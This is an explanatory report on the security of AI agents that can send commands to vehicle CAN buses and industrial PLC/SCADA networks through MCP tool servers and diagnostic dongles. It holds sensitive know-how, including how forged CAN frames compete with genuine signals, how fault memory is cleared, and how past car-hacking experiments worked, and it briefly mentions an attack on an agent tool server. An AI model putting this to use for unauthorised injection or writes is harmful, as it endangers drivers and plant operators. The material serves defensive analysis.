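# Security of AI agents that can write to vehicle and industrial control networks

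## Control networks, AI agents and what write access means

A control network carries the measurements and commands that run a physical machine. Cars, factories, power stations, water works and large buildings all have them. For most of their history, these networks connected only devices from known suppliers and the people who operated or repaired those devices. Developers have now begun to connect AI agents too. An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, has software carry it out and reads the result. Some connections only let the agent read data, while others let it send commands. A wrong or forged command can open a valve, stop a pump or change how a brake controller behaves.

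Engineers call the industrial side operational technology, or OT. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines OT in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) as programmable systems that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. A car arguably fits that definition, but the car industry developed its own networks and vocabulary, so this section covers vehicles and industrial systems separately.

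### Inside a vehicle

A modern car can contain up to about 100 electronic control units (ECUs), small computers that each control a part of the car such as the engine, brakes, wipers or windows. ECUs need data from one another; the gearbox controller, for example, needs the engine speed. Running a separate wire between every such pair would take a lot of copper, so in 1983 Bosch started work on the Controller Area Network, or CAN bus, a shared pair of wires to which many ECUs connect.

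An ECU broadcasts short messages on the bus, each with at most eight bytes of data in the original version. Every other ECU receives each message and keeps it if its software uses it. The message carries a label that identifies its content and sets its priority, but no sender address. If two ECUs start transmitting at once, the higher-priority message continues and the other ECU stops and retries, so urgent data get through without a central scheduler.

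Most cars have several buses, perhaps one for the engine and brakes and another for comfort functions. A gateway is an ECU that connects two or more of them and copies across the messages its configuration allows. How much it blocks depends on the manufacturer.

The OBD-II port is the standard diagnostic socket inside the cabin. US regulators have required it on new light vehicles since 1996, mainly for emissions inspections, and EU law requires a diagnostic port too. *pwnobd* (Gesteira-Miñarro, Gutiérrez et al., 2025), a study of the security of plug-in diagnostic devices, notes that the port often reaches a subset of the car's CAN buses and cites research that found poor separation between the networks behind it. The car's locked doors limit who can use the port, but dongles weaken that limit. Drivers plug these small adapters into the port to collect data, and the adapters connect to a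 phone over Bluetooth or Wi-Fi, or to a company's server over the mobile network. Many dongles use the command set of the ELM327, a chip that translates simple text commands into vehicle messages, so almost any program can easily operate them.

Two sets of services run over the port. The basic OBD-II services let a tester read emissions-related data and fault codes, and clear those codes. Workshops and manufacturers also use Unified Diagnostic Services (UDS), which can do much more. UDS requests can read live data, write stored values, switch outputs on and off, run built-in routines and load new software. The tester sends a request to an ECU, which returns either a positive response or a negative one with a reason. An ECU can refuse a request because the engine is running, the car is moving too fast, or the tester has not unlocked the function. The requests it accepts also depend on its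 current diagnostic session, since each session enables a different set of services.

### Inside a plant

The basic unit of industrial control is the loop. In a water tank, for example, a sensor measures the level and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a setpoint (the level the operators want) and commands an actuator, such as a pump or valve, to correct any difference. The loop repeats for as long as the plant runs, and each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes.

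The controller is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that an engineer programs for that process. Operators watch the loop on a screen called the human-machine interface (HMI), where they can also change setpoints and other parameters. Engineers use a separate computer, the engineering workstation, to load programs into the PLC. A database called a historian stores the readings.

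Utilities cannot staff all their distant pumping stations or substations, so they use supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software to gather readings from these sites in one control centre and send commands back. In one example layout from NIST, the control centre polls its field devices at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends new setpoints as needed. The PLC on site keeps running the loop in the meantime. Some hazardous processes also have a safety system, a separate controller or circuit that brings the equipment to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold, whatever the main controller commands.

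Three protocols recur in this field:

- Modbus, which the PLC maker Modicon published in 1979, lets one device read or write numbered memory locations in another.
- S7comm is Siemens' own protocol for its S7 controllers, and engineering software uses it to exchange data with a PLC, load programs into it and start or stop it.
- OPC UA is a newer standard that works across manufacturers and presents a plant's data as named objects, with signing and encryption available to owners who switch them on.

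Engineers commonly classify this equipment with the Purdue model, a hierarchy that runs from the physical process at level 0 to the corporate network at level 5. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, lists typical uses of AI at each level.

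| Purdue level | Equipment | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training predictive models |
| 1, local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies or balance loads |
| 2, local supervision | SCADA systems, operator screens | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3, site-wide supervision | Historians, production management systems | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
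| 4 and 5, business networks | Corporate IT | Language models and agents for workflows, analysis of plant and IT data |

On this account, language models typically sit at levels 4 and 5, possibly working on data exported from the plant, while the models at levels 0 to 3 are mostly narrow predictive ones. This arrangement poses little risk to the control network as long as data only flow upwards. An agent on the business network with a working command path to a PLC can in effect act at level 1, wherever its server is. Plants usually put barriers between the levels, and NIST recommends a buffer zone so that no traffic passes directly between the corporate and control networks. A tool that forwards an agent's commands to the PLC needs an opening in that barrier.

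### Agents, tools and the Model Context Protocol

A large language model takes in text (and often images) and produces text, so it cannot open a valve by itself. To turn it into an agent, a developer wraps it in a program and gives it tools, which are named functions that the agent may call. For example, a water utility might provide one tool that reads a tank's level and another that sets a pump's speed. The program gives the model a description of both tools along with the user's request. The model then produces a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and specifies its inputs, such as pump 2 at 60 per cent. Ordinary software executes the call and returns the result to the model, which produces either another call or a final answer.

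A tool server is a program that offers tools and carries out calls to them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in 2024, is a common standard for connecting agents to tool servers, so that developers do not have to write a new connection for every pairing. The agent's program requests a list of tools from the server. Each entry has a name, a plain-language description and a schema that formally specifies the tool's inputs. To use a tool, the program sends the server a call with the tool's name and the inputs.

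The Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and invoke them on its own, based on the context and the user's prompts. The specification says there "should" always be a human who can deny a call, but it reserves "must" for obligations and does not prescribe how the user takes part. A developer can therefore follow the specification and still build an agent whose individual tool calls nobody supervises.

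AI agents can vary their output and retry failed calls, and both behaviours are a poor fit for control equipment. Engineers usually build some randomness into a language model's output, as CISA notes, so the same prompt does not always give the same response, whereas they choose PLCs because the same inputs and stored state give the same output every time. For retries, MCP distinguishes malformed requests from failures that the model could correct, and its specification gives an out-of-range value as an example of the second kind. The agent's program should pass such an error back to the model so that it can adjust the input and call again. This is useful when a date is badly formatted, but it also means that the agent may resend a refused pump-speed command a moment later with a different number.

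### Four classes of write access

Write access is the ability to change a value on the network or a device's state, program or firmware. It is easy to grant by accident because reading and writing mostly use the same connection. A diagnostic adapter has to transmit a request even to read a fault code, and a Modbus connection that can read a tank level can normally also overwrite a setpoint. Such a connection is "read-only" because software blocks requests that would change something. NIST notes that many asset management systems, which owners install to monitor their equipment, are also technically able to change the configuration of sensors and actuators.

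The kinds of change differ a lot in how deep they go and how hard they are to undo, so it helps to number them.

**Class 1 commands change a value or setpoint**, or switch a single output such as a fan. The value could be how long a car's headlights stay on after the driver locks the doors, or the target level of a water tank in a plant. Someone who noted the old value can usually write it back in seconds. An exception is a command that clears an ECU's fault memory, because no further command can recover the fault codes or the data stored with them. The physical effects of a Class 1 command may also be permanent. In 2000 a rejected job applicant in Maroochy Shire, Australia, reportedly used a radio transmitter on as many as 46 occasions to break into the controls of a sewage system and alter the data for its pumping stations. The data could be corrected, but about 264,000 gallons of raw sewage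 had gone into rivers and parks.

**Class 2: run a routine or change a device's mode.** Many cars have a workshop routine that runs the anti-lock brake pump while a mechanic bleeds air from the lines. An industrial example is switching a PLC from "run" to "stop". Another command can normally restore the mode, but it doesn't reverse any movement that happened during the routine, and a stopped process may not restart cleanly. NIST notes that operators often cannot stop and start industrial control systems without affecting production, and often have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead.

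**Class 3: change the controller's program or configuration.** An ECU may hold a configuration that lists the car's equipment, such as a tow bar, and a workshop updates it after fitting one. In a plant, an engineer loads a new program into a PLC. Unlike a class 1 write, which changes a number the program uses, a class 3 write changes what the device does with its numbers. The change usually persists through restarts, and the operator's screen may look the same as before. Network traffic alone doesn't always show which class a write belongs to. UDS has one general service for writing stored data, which can change a trivial preference or an important configuration, so classifying a request requires knowing what the stored item does.

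Undoing a class 3 change means reloading a known good copy, which is possible only if somebody kept one. NIST lists missing backups of critical configurations among the common weaknesses of OT. It also advises owners to leave the physical key on a PLC in the "Run" position except during active programming. On many models, that position blocks program changes over the network.

**Class 4: replace the firmware.** Firmware is the basic software that the device's program and everything else on it depend on. A dealer may replace an engine ECU's firmware over UDS during a recall, and a plant engineer may do the same to a PLC to fix a security flaw. This is the hardest class to reverse. If the new firmware starts properly and the device accepts older versions, a technician can reinstall the previous one. If the transfer fails halfway or the image is faulty, the device may not start, and someone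 then has to repair it on a workbench or replace it. This takes longer at a remote site such as a pumping station, because a technician has to travel there first. Malicious firmware could also reject later updates or report false readings.

The numbering reflects how deep within the device a write reaches. The danger also depends on the process. For example, a bad setpoint in a chemical reactor can do more harm in ten minutes than a failed firmware update on a car's radio.

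### Why the oldest protocols trust anyone on the wire

According to NIST, early OT systems were isolated and ran proprietary protocols on specialised hardware. Sending a command required physical access to the site and the equipment. Similarly, the CAN bus ran inside the car and connected parts the manufacturer had chosen. Its designers protected it well against accidental errors, such as those caused by electrical noise and broken parts, but they hardly had to consider a hostile sender.

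Checking identities was also difficult because controllers had little spare memory or processing power, and many control loops cannot tolerate delay. In an emergency, it is dangerous for an operator to have to find a password first. So a receiver on one of these networks generally acts on any well-formed command, whoever sent it. According to the NIST guide, "Many OT protocols have no authentication at any level".

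This isolation has since gradually disappeared. Owners wanted remote maintenance and access to plant data from the office, and Ethernet, internet protocols and wireless links replaced much of the older wiring. The devices have changed more slowly. Industrial components commonly stay in service for 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, and many lack the computing resources for modern security functions. A controller designed for a locked cabinet may now be reachable from an office network, and a car's internal bus may be reachable from a nearby phone.

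## How a model's output becomes a command on the network

A model's tool call must pass through several programs and at least one piece of hardware before it reaches an engine controller or a pump. Each one rewrites the call in its own format, and some information is lost every time. The final network message doesn't show what the user asked for or that an AI agent was involved. A question about a car's engine speed is a short enough example to trace from the model to the engine controller and back.

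### From a driver's question to the engine and back

A driver might ask an assistant that connects to the car through a dongle in the OBD-II port, "Is my engine idling too fast?" *W600 Embedded OBD2 MCP Server*, by the developer castlebbs, documents how such a request is handled, down to the serial line. For a hackathon, castlebbs's team replaced the Wi-Fi firmware of a cheap dongle so that the tool server runs inside the dongle.

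The agent's program first puts the question and the tool list into the model's context, the text it works from. castlebbs's server offers a status tool, which reports on the dongle, and send_elm327_command, which passes a text command to the adapter chip. The model decides whether to call a tool, and which one, using only the names, descriptions and schemas. The setup steps in Inductive Automation's *MCP Module Early Access*, for the SCADA platform Ignition, include writing a description "to help your LLM choose to invoke it". Anything the developer knew but left out of the description doesn't reach the model. The reviews in Glama's *OBD MCP Server*, a directory entry for another vehicle server, criticise a tool that reads engine data because its description never explains the input format.

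The model then has to turn "engine idling" into text the tool accepts, in this case 01 0C, where 01 is the OBD-II service for current data and 0C is the item number for engine speed. The tool call consists of the tool's name, this text and a number for matching the reply to the request. It doesn't include the conversation, so the tool server can't check whether the driver asked about engine speed.

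The server checks that the call is well formed, looks up the tool and passes the text to the driver, the code that operates the adapter hardware. castlebbs's sample calls contain no password or key, so nothing in them identifies the sender.

The driver sends the text over a serial line to the dongle's second chip, an ELM327, and by default waits two seconds for a reply. If none comes, it reports a timeout. The request may never have reached the car, or the car may have acted on it and the reply was lost, and the agent can't tell which from the timeout. This hardly matters for a read, because the agent can ask again, but retrying a write could repeat a command the car has already carried out.

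The ELM327 turns the text into a vehicle message. Its data sheet, *ELM327 OBD to RS232 Interpreter*, lists automatic detection of nine OBD protocols, so neither the model nor the server has to identify the car's protocol. On a CAN bus, the chip adds the label of a diagnostic request and a byte that gives the length. These additions take up room in a message that holds only eight bytes. QuantexLab warns in a command reference for the chip that a caller who supplies all eight bytes with automatic formatting on may lose some of them.

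The bus then carries a message with two meaningful bytes, 01 and 0C. A mechanic's scan tool produces the same message, and the engine ECU answers both in the same way, with 41 0C 1A F8. These are hexadecimal numbers, the base-16 notation that engineers use for bytes. The 41 is the service number plus 40, which marks a positive response, and 0C repeats the item number. The last two bytes hold the speed in quarters of a revolution per minute. In decimal they are 26 and 248, and the first of them counts 256s:

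(26 × 256 + 248) / 4 = 6,904 / 4 = 1,726 rpm

Some servers do this calculation and return a speed in rpm. Others pass on the adapter's text and leave the calculation to the model. If the model doesn't divide by four, it gets 6,904 rpm, which is plausible for a sports car at full throttle. Swapping the two bytes gives about 15,900 rpm, which an attentive reader would notice is impossible for a road car.

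The result goes back into the model's context as text, often without its source. Pátek's *DIY AI Car Diagnostics with a $15 Bluetooth Adapter and Python* reprints a real exchange with an adapter in which the reply contains only data bytes and doesn't identify the ECU that answered. castlebbs's firmware includes a simulator that can answer OBD requests when no car is connected, and the server in Glama's entry briefly caches recent readings. Unless the server attaches a source and a time, the model can't distinguish a live reading from an old or simulated one.

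The reading of 1,726 rpm also does not answer the driver's question. A warm engine usually idles below 1,000 rpm, but a cold one idles faster, and the driver may have been pressing the accelerator. A careful agent would request the coolant temperature and throttle position next, and each request would take the same route.

In a plant, an industrial interface such as OPC UA takes the adapter's place. The agent can address a variable by name, such as a temperature setpoint, so the command keeps more of its meaning. The person who programs the PLC decides which variables an outside program may read or write, but can easily grant write access by accident. According to Cybus's documentation on Beckhoff controllers, a variable published over OPC UA is readable and writable unless the programmer sets otherwise. A setpoint that an engineer published years ago for a dashboard may therefore accept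 an agent's writes.

### Clearing fault codes takes the same route

On castlebbs's server, an agent can clear the car's fault codes with the same tool that reads the engine speed, changing only the text in the command field. The request to clear codes is shorter than the one to read engine speed because it contains only a service number. It doesn't name a fault code, so the sender can't erase one code and keep the rest.

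py-obdii's *Mode 04*, from the documentation of a Python library for these adapters, lists the fault codes, the check-engine light and the freeze-frame data among the things the command clears. A freeze frame is the set of sensor readings that the ECU saved when it detected the fault. The command also resets the readiness monitors, which record whether the car has completed its emissions self-tests. The car then has to run those tests again, which can take days of ordinary driving, and until it has, it may not pass an emissions inspection. The fault itself is still there. The warning light may well come back, but the readings from the first occurrence won't.

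python-OBD, another such library, lists no response value for the command that erases the codes, so the car's reply doesn't include a copy of them. An agent that might need the codes has to read and save them first.

Such a record helped Pátek investigate a fault in his own car. The folding roof of his 2010 Ford Focus had stopped working, but the roof's control module had stored no fault codes, while the passenger door module had stored two. Pátek loaded these results from an earlier scan into a simulated adapter and had Claude, Anthropic's language model, query it through his tool server. Claude suggested that the roof controller signals the windows to move before it folds the roof, and stops if one doesn't respond. Ford's service documentation supported this explanation, though Pátek had not yet confirmed it by repairing the window. A command to clear the door module's codes before the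 scan would have erased the only electronic clue.

His repository has a command for clearing codes, which requires explicit confirmation, but he did not use it in the experiment. He left out actuator tests and module coding entirely, because a command at the wrong moment could move a part while someone's hand is near it.

### What vehicle tool servers let an agent do

Glama's *MCP-CAN* entry describes a simulator for experiments that runs imitation ECUs on a virtual bus and gives the agent five tools. These read, decode, filter and monitor messages and look up signal names, but none of them transmits. The package can also send an OBD-II request, but the entry lists this as a command for a person at a terminal. Physical MCP's guide *MCP Servers for Fleet and Telematics* includes OBD-II requests among the agent's tools, so it is worth checking which tools the installed version gives the agent.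 On Linux, the owner can connect MCP-CAN to a real bus.

The OBD MCP Server is much stricter about real cars. Its seven tools list vehicles, report connection status, read a fixed set of engine values, read fault codes, take a snapshot of an ECU and manage a local list of issues. An agent can write only notes in a database on the user's computer. The server's core checks each request before it reaches the driver, and no tool accepts a free-form command. Owners can add UDS reads through a configuration file, but not writes. According to Glama's entry, third-party driver plugins, which are off by default, could bypass the checks, and the developers have not validated the adapter connection on real hardware.

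TestO is a diagnostic program built on EDIABAS, BMW's interface to its ECUs, and it gives each of its 13 tools a safety label. Nine are labeled "read" and mostly inspect TestO's configuration, logged data and lists of what an ECU offers. Two are labeled "vehicle" and communicate with the car. One of these reads fault codes, and the other runs any single job, a named function that the ECU's file defines. The tool that clears fault codes is labeled "dangerous". The only tool labeled "write" runs arbitrary JavaScript inside TestO.

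These labels apply to tools rather than to the effects of individual calls. A job that reads an oxygen sensor and a job that switches an output would both run under "vehicle", and a script's effect depends entirely on its contents. A label doesn't stop a call by itself. According to TestO's documentation, well-behaved client programs ask the user before a "vehicle" or "dangerous" call. The documentation doesn't mention "write" calls there, although these include scripts, the most open-ended thing an agent can send.

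castlebbs's dongle accepts any text that the adapter chip does, which makes it the least restricted of these servers that connect through the diagnostic port. What happens next is up to the gateway and the ECUs. castlebbs calls it a fun project and advises against letting an agent control a car directly without more controls. Putting a tool server inside a small device no longer takes much custom work, however. Espressif's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* documents a ready-made component for the company's microcontrollers, with volume and brightness controls as the example.

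Fleet servers send commands to the manufacturer's or telematics company's servers, which pass them to the car over the mobile network, so no dongle is needed. Physical MCP lists one for the telematics platform Flespi that generates 157 tools automatically, and another that combines recorded Tesla data with live commands through Tesla's interface. The guide's examples of writes include opening a car's doors and immobilising it remotely, and it recommends that a person confirm every such call. Locking the doors and guarding the diagnostic port don't protect against commands sent this way. A mistake could also affect more than one car, since a single account may control a whole fleet.

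### Industrial products: which write and which advise

Most of the automation vendors' products from 2025 and 2026 can write, but mainly to an engineering project on a workstation rather than to a running PLC. One example is the tool server that CODESYS released in April 2026 for its PLC programming software. CODESYS's *AI Meets IEC 61131-3* describes a workflow in which an engineer asks for a new control function, and the model writes the code, runs the compiler, reads the errors and tries again until the code compiles. Each write changes the open project immediately. CODESYS recommends version control because its software offers only limited ways to undo changes. Tools for monitoring and debugging a live controller are planned but not yet available.

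Siemens' *Eigen Engineering Agent* does similar work in TIA Portal, the programming software for Siemens PLCs. Siemens introduced it around the start of May 2026 in *Meet Eigen Engineering Agent*. It writes PLC code, configures hardware and networks, and reads and writes motor drive parameters, which can include torque limits. With either product, a mistake in the project becomes a class 3 change (one to the controller's program or configuration) once somebody loads the project into the equipment.

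Ignition's MCP module is harder to classify because whether an agent can write to the plant depends on what each customer has scripted. When Inductive Automation (2025) announced the module that September, it planned tools for live plant data, databases and configuration. The early-access release contains no tools, so users write their own as scripts. The sample configuration uses a wildcard to expose every tool in a project. Inductive Automation considers this useful for testing, and an owner can replace the wildcard with a list of chosen tools.

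Beckhoff's assistant for machine operators mostly advises. According to Beckhoff's *TwinCAT 3 CoAgent for Operations*, it monitors process values, looks for deviations and proposes steps for a service technician. But in Beckhoff's November 2025 demonstration, *Physical AI with TwinCAT CoAgent for Operations*, it turned voice commands into a program for an industrial robot. Beckhoff's separate engineering assistant generates operator screens and links them to PLC variables, and Beckhoff leaves it to the user to verify the results.

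Independent developers have connected agents to live systems. The *WinCC Unified MCP Server* works with Siemens' operator software and can write to tags (the named values in a SCADA system) and acknowledge and reset alarms. *WinCC V8 MCP Server* (Vogler, 2025) can write to one tag or a batch of tags in an older Siemens product. *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown* (veganmosfet, 2025) describes an attack on this server in a mock-up. Glama's *API Reference* for a community Ignition server lists tools that range from writing a single tag to deleting a tag provider and every tag in it.

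Two third-party servers for TIA Portal can transfer a project to a controller. feelautom advertises more than 120 tools for *T-IA Connect (Siemens TIA Portal)*, including one for downloading, the engineers' term for loading a program into a PLC. *TiaCommander* groups 230 actions, including deployment, into 19 tools, so a user who approves one tool by name approves about a dozen different actions on average.

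Other developers have kept to a narrower set of operations. Glama's *Beckhoff PLC MCP Server* only reads data. Adsify's *MCP Server*, also for PLCs, is off by default and requires a separate permission for its write tool. PyPI's *wago plc mcp server* can change device parameters and run built-in methods on WAGO controllers, but it cannot access the control program's input and output data.

### Raw messages and stated intents

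Suppose an agent needs to set pump 2 to 60 per cent. A developer could give it a tool for setting the pump, or one that sends any message to the network. Both can produce the same network message, but the pump tool gives the server much more information to check.

| What the tool accepts | What the agent supplies | What the server can readily check |
|---|---|---|
| A raw message | Bytes | Whether the message is well formed |
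| A register write | A register number and a value | Whether the register exists and the value fits |
| A tag write | A tag name and a value | The data type, and any limits the engineer set for that tag |
| A stated intent | A pump and a speed in per cent | The pump, the allowed range and the pump's current state |

With Modbus, a call to a lower-level tool reveals little about what a write will do. The value 600 in a numbered register could mean 60.0 per cent on one motor drive and 600 rpm on another. Some manuals also count registers from 1 while the messages count from 0, so a model that copies a number from the manual may write to the neighbouring register. These mistakes still produce valid Modbus messages, so the server would need a register map for that particular drive to detect them. A developer who has added one has already done most of the work of building an intent-level tool.

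The effect of a message can also depend on what the agent sent earlier, because the ELM327 accepts commands that change its own settings, including the protocol it uses, and castlebbs's tool takes these through the same field as vehicle requests. A filter that examines each call separately would miss this. Blocking known dangerous commands isn't enough either, because manufacturers define many functions of their own and the same stored item can mean different things in different ECUs. An allowlist of exact messages is safer, but a short one does much the same job as a set of named tools, which people find easier to read.

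Readability matters because a person may have to approve the call, or read it in a log after an accident. Most operators can judge "set pump 2 to 60 per cent" but not a string of hexadecimal bytes.

Intent-level tools take more work because the developer has to understand the equipment and write a tool for each action. An error in converting per cent into a register value affects every call. These tools also do not support uses that nobody planned for. *Building an MCP Server for OBD-II Vehicle Diagnostics* (janspoerer, 2025) describes a server built because an ordinary scanner could not show a Mercedes's transmission-fluid readings. The server can read arbitrary standard or manufacturer-specific data, whereas a fixed list of common engine values would not have helped. This is a reasonable argument for broad read tools, as long as the server enforces the restriction to reads, but a weaker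 one for broad write tools, because an unplanned write can move machinery.

A tool with a descriptive name can still be unsafe. Physical MCP's *MCP Servers for Industrial Manufacturing* gives set_part_count_target as an example of a plant tool, alongside the lower-level read_register. An operator can tell from the first name what the call is for, but the server still has to reject an absurd target. A pump tool that accepts any speed at any time can run a pump dry. A tool with sensible limits can check whether 60 per cent is an acceptable speed for that pump, but not whether the user asked for it, because the tool call doesn't include the conversation.

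## Why vehicle and industrial networks accept injected messages

Message injection means sending a message on a control network that receivers accept even though the sender was not authorized to send it. A tool server can reject only the bad commands that pass through it. A hijacked adapter, or a second program on the same computer, can bypass the server and transmit directly on the network. The receiving device then has to tell good commands from bad ones by itself, and on most vehicle buses and many industrial networks it has very little information for doing so.

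### What a CAN message contains

Engineers call a CAN message a frame. A standard frame with eight bytes of data takes up at least 111 bits on the bus, including the short gap that must follow it.

| Part of the frame | Bits | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 1 | Alerts the other devices |
| Label | 11 | Identifies the content and sets the priority |
| Control bits | 7 | Give the frame type and the data length |
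| Data | 64 | Holds the values |
| Checksum | 16 | Reveals transmission errors |
| Acknowledgement | 2 | Confirms that some device received the frame |
| End marker and gap | 10 | Separate the frame from the next one |

None of these fields identifies the sender. The checksum detects bits flipped by electrical noise, but it doesn't prevent forgery, because the CAN hardware in any device computes a correct checksum for whatever it transmits. Every device that receives the frame intact sets the same acknowledgement bit, so the sender can tell that at least one device received it, but not which one.

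The manufacturer normally assigns each label to one ECU, so only the engine ECU should send the engine speed. The bus hardware doesn't enforce this. Foster, Prudhomme and colleagues (2015) point out in *Fast and Vulnerable* that any device on the bus can send any message, and that the receiving ECU can't tell a forged message from a genuine one.

The receiving software usually makes forgery easier. Most signals repeat at a fixed interval, and an ECU typically keeps the latest value for each label and acts on it. This makes sense in a car, where a speed reading from two seconds ago is useless, but it also means that a normal-looking forged value replaces the genuine one until the next genuine message arrives.

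### Competing with the genuine sender

That next message usually arrives soon, so anyone who forges a repeating signal has to compete with the ECU that really sends it. Bus speed sets the terms. The 111 bits above are a minimum, because after five equal bits in a row a CAN sender inserts an opposite one to keep the receivers' clocks in step. In an eight-byte frame this can add up to 24 bits, for a total of 135. On a bus that runs at 500 kbit/s, a common speed, the limits are:

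500,000 / 135 ≈ 3,700 frames a second

500,000 / 111 ≈ 4,500 frames a second

Each frame takes about a quarter of a millisecond. If the genuine ECU sends its signal every 10 ms, its frames use less than 3 per cent of the bus, leaving time for roughly 40 other frames between one and the next.

A single forged frame in that gap affects the receiver for at most 10 ms. If the forger also sends one every 10 ms, the receiver flips between the two values, and on average each is in force about half the time. Sending a forged frame every millisecond keeps the forged value in force at least 90 per cent of the time, but uses 22 to 27 per cent of the bus's capacity. A half-empty bus has room for that, though less urgent messages will wait longer, and timing-based monitoring can easily detect a tenfold jump in one message's rate.

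An injected value that is in force 90 per cent of the time may still not control anything. A slow actuator in effect averages the injected and genuine values. An ECU that sees a reading jump back and forth may record a fault and fall back on a default. If both senders start at the same instant, the priority rule can't separate their frames, because the labels are identical. The frames then clash in the data field, and both devices detect an error and try again.

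An injected diagnostic request doesn't have to compete with legitimate copies that an ECU sends every 10 ms, so a single request from the diagnostic port can be enough to run a routine or clear the fault memory.

An AI agent can send a diagnostic command with one tool call, but forging a signal one call at a time would have little effect. A language model often needs a second or more to produce a call, and in that second the genuine ECU sends another hundred frames. To forge the signal effectively, the agent would need a tool that repeats the message on its own. Limiting how often a tool may transmit therefore protects fairly well against forged signals but poorly against diagnostic commands.

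### What stops some injected messages in a car

A gateway between the diagnostic port and the other buses can drop ordinary signals from the port, since a workshop tester has no reason to send an engine speed. It has to let diagnostic requests through so that mechanics can do their work. A stricter gateway forwards requests that read data but blocks those that change something until the tester has been authenticated. A gateway at the port doesn't protect against a compromised ECU already on the protected side.

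An ECU behind the gateway can still reject a diagnostic request if the car is moving. But it often gets the car's speed from another ECU over the same kind of bus, so the check can depend on a message that an attacker could also forge.

Many receivers also run plausibility checks. An ECU might reject a road speed that jumps from 30 to 200 km/h in 10 ms, compare two sensors that should agree, or check that the counter in each message has gone up by one. Engineers added most of these checks to catch broken sensors and lost messages. They make forgery harder, especially the comparison of independent sensors, but someone who knows the message format can supply the right counter, and a false value within the normal range will pass a range check.

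### The experiments of 2010 and 2015

Koscher, Czeskis and colleagues (2010), in *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile*, were the first to test comprehensively how well a car's limits on network commands held. They connected a laptop to the diagnostic ports of two cars of the same model, testing first parts on a bench, then a whole car on jack stands, and finally a car on a closed runway. They could falsify the instrument panel, stop the engine, brake individual wheels and keep the brakes from responding to the driver. The standards called for certain electronic control units to refuse requests to stop communicating or enter reprogramming mode when this would be dangerous, but those in these cars accepted such requests with the wheels turning.

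The usual objection to this work was that an attacker needed close physical access to the car. In 2011, members of the same group partly answered that objection with remote attacks, including one through the telematics unit, the built-in computer that connects the car to the mobile network.

Valasek and Miller (2015) then addressed the objection in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* by attacking an unmodified 2014 Jeep Cherokee and gaining physical control of some of its functions. Fortune (2015) described a demonstration in which they sent commands through the entertainment system from miles away while *Wired* reporter Andy Greenberg drove the Jeep on a highway. The commands could reach the dashboard functions, steering, brakes and transmission.

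The extent of that control varied by function. Greenberg reported that the transmission cut out at highway speed, but the researchers could take over the steering only when the Jeep was in reverse. A condition in the car's software apparently still restricted steering after the researchers had reached the bus. The car was still unsafe, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles, according to eWeek's *Researchers Demo How They Hacked a Jeep Remotely* (2015).

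### A dongle that only had to listen

The telematics dongle that Foster and colleagues studied is the closest early precedent for an agent's adapter. It had a GPS receiver, a motion sensor, a mobile modem and a chip that connected it to the CAN bus. The insurer Metromile used such dongles to charge customers by the mile, which does not require write access.

The researchers note that the dongle's designers could have built hardware that only receives, but used an ordinary CAN chip, which can also transmit. On the newer firmware, the researchers could send any frame they liked. An older version did not transmit when the ignition was off, so the researchers replaced that part of the firmware with a copy that lacked the check.

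Receive-only hardware would work for a dongle that only reads traffic already on the bus, but not for most agents' adapters, which have to send requests.

Getting into the dongle took no special equipment. Every unit the researchers tested contained the same private key for its administrator account, so anyone who extracted the key from one unit could use it on the others. The dongle also accepted software updates without checking for a signature or checking which server they came from. Some units were protected from direct internet connections only because their mobile operator put customers behind shared addresses, which not every operator did. Internet searches for two identifying features found about 1,500 likely units with one and about 3,000 with the other, mostly on Spanish networks.

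For the demonstration, the researchers assumed that an attacker knew the dongle's phone number and had prepared messages for that particular car. While a volunteer drove at low speed, they turned on the wipers, applied the brakes and, separately, disabled the brakes. They stayed close by for safety, but the method did not depend on distance. Preparing the messages had taken them only a few days, although they had never worked with that car before.

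Add-on devices are harder to fix than built-in ones. Mobile Devices, the manufacturer, said later software had corrected many of the problems and that customers should not have deployed units with the debugging functions switched on. But the researchers found neither the corrections nor the safer settings on recent units in use. A carmaker can update its own telematics unit during a service visit, but not a dongle that an insurer posted to the driver.

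An agent's adapter carries the same hardware risk, but an attacker who can influence the agent may not need a flaw in the adapter. Foster's group had to break into the dongle before they could send messages through it. An adapter like castlebbs's accepts any text command from the agent, so it sends such messages as part of its normal operation.

### What has changed in cars since then

Some manufacturers now filter the diagnostic port much more strictly. Around 2018, Fiat Chrysler began fitting a security gateway that lets an unregistered tester read data but not clear fault codes or run actuator tests. Some cars also attach message authentication codes to their more important signals. These codes prove that a message came from a holder of the secret key. Newer versions of CAN carry up to 64 data bytes, which leaves more room for the codes, but the basic frame still has no field that identifies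 its sender.

These protections vary by model and year, and the older design is still common. Foster and Koscher (2015) wrote in *Exploring Controller Area Networks* that all modern cars relied on CAN. Cars from that period are still on the road, and their owners are probably among the most likely to buy a cheap adapter.

Criminals have also used injection. Gesteira-Miñarro and colleagues cite a 2023 account by the engineer Ken Tindell of thieves who unlocked cars by imitating the ECU that checks the electronic key. The thieves reached the bus through wiring accessible from outside the car, so neither locked doors nor a filter at the diagnostic port could stop them.

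Dongles have improved, but some still have security weaknesses. In 2025, Gesteira-Miñarro and colleagues connected three models to an ECU simulator, and all three could send arbitrary CAN frames. All three also accepted a new Bluetooth connection after ten idle minutes, so a stranger could connect to a dongle that the driver had left plugged in. None allowed a second connection while the first was active.

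After a researcher reported in 2016 that one of the three, the BlueDriver, accepted Bluetooth connections without authentication, its maker added encryption, a list of permitted actions and a rule that the dongle reject new connections after 60 seconds. Gesteira-Miñarro and colleagues found that the two firmware versions they tested, including the latest, no longer enforced the time limit, so a fix in one version may be missing from later ones. They also found undocumented commands that turned off the usual diagnostic formatting and changed the message label.

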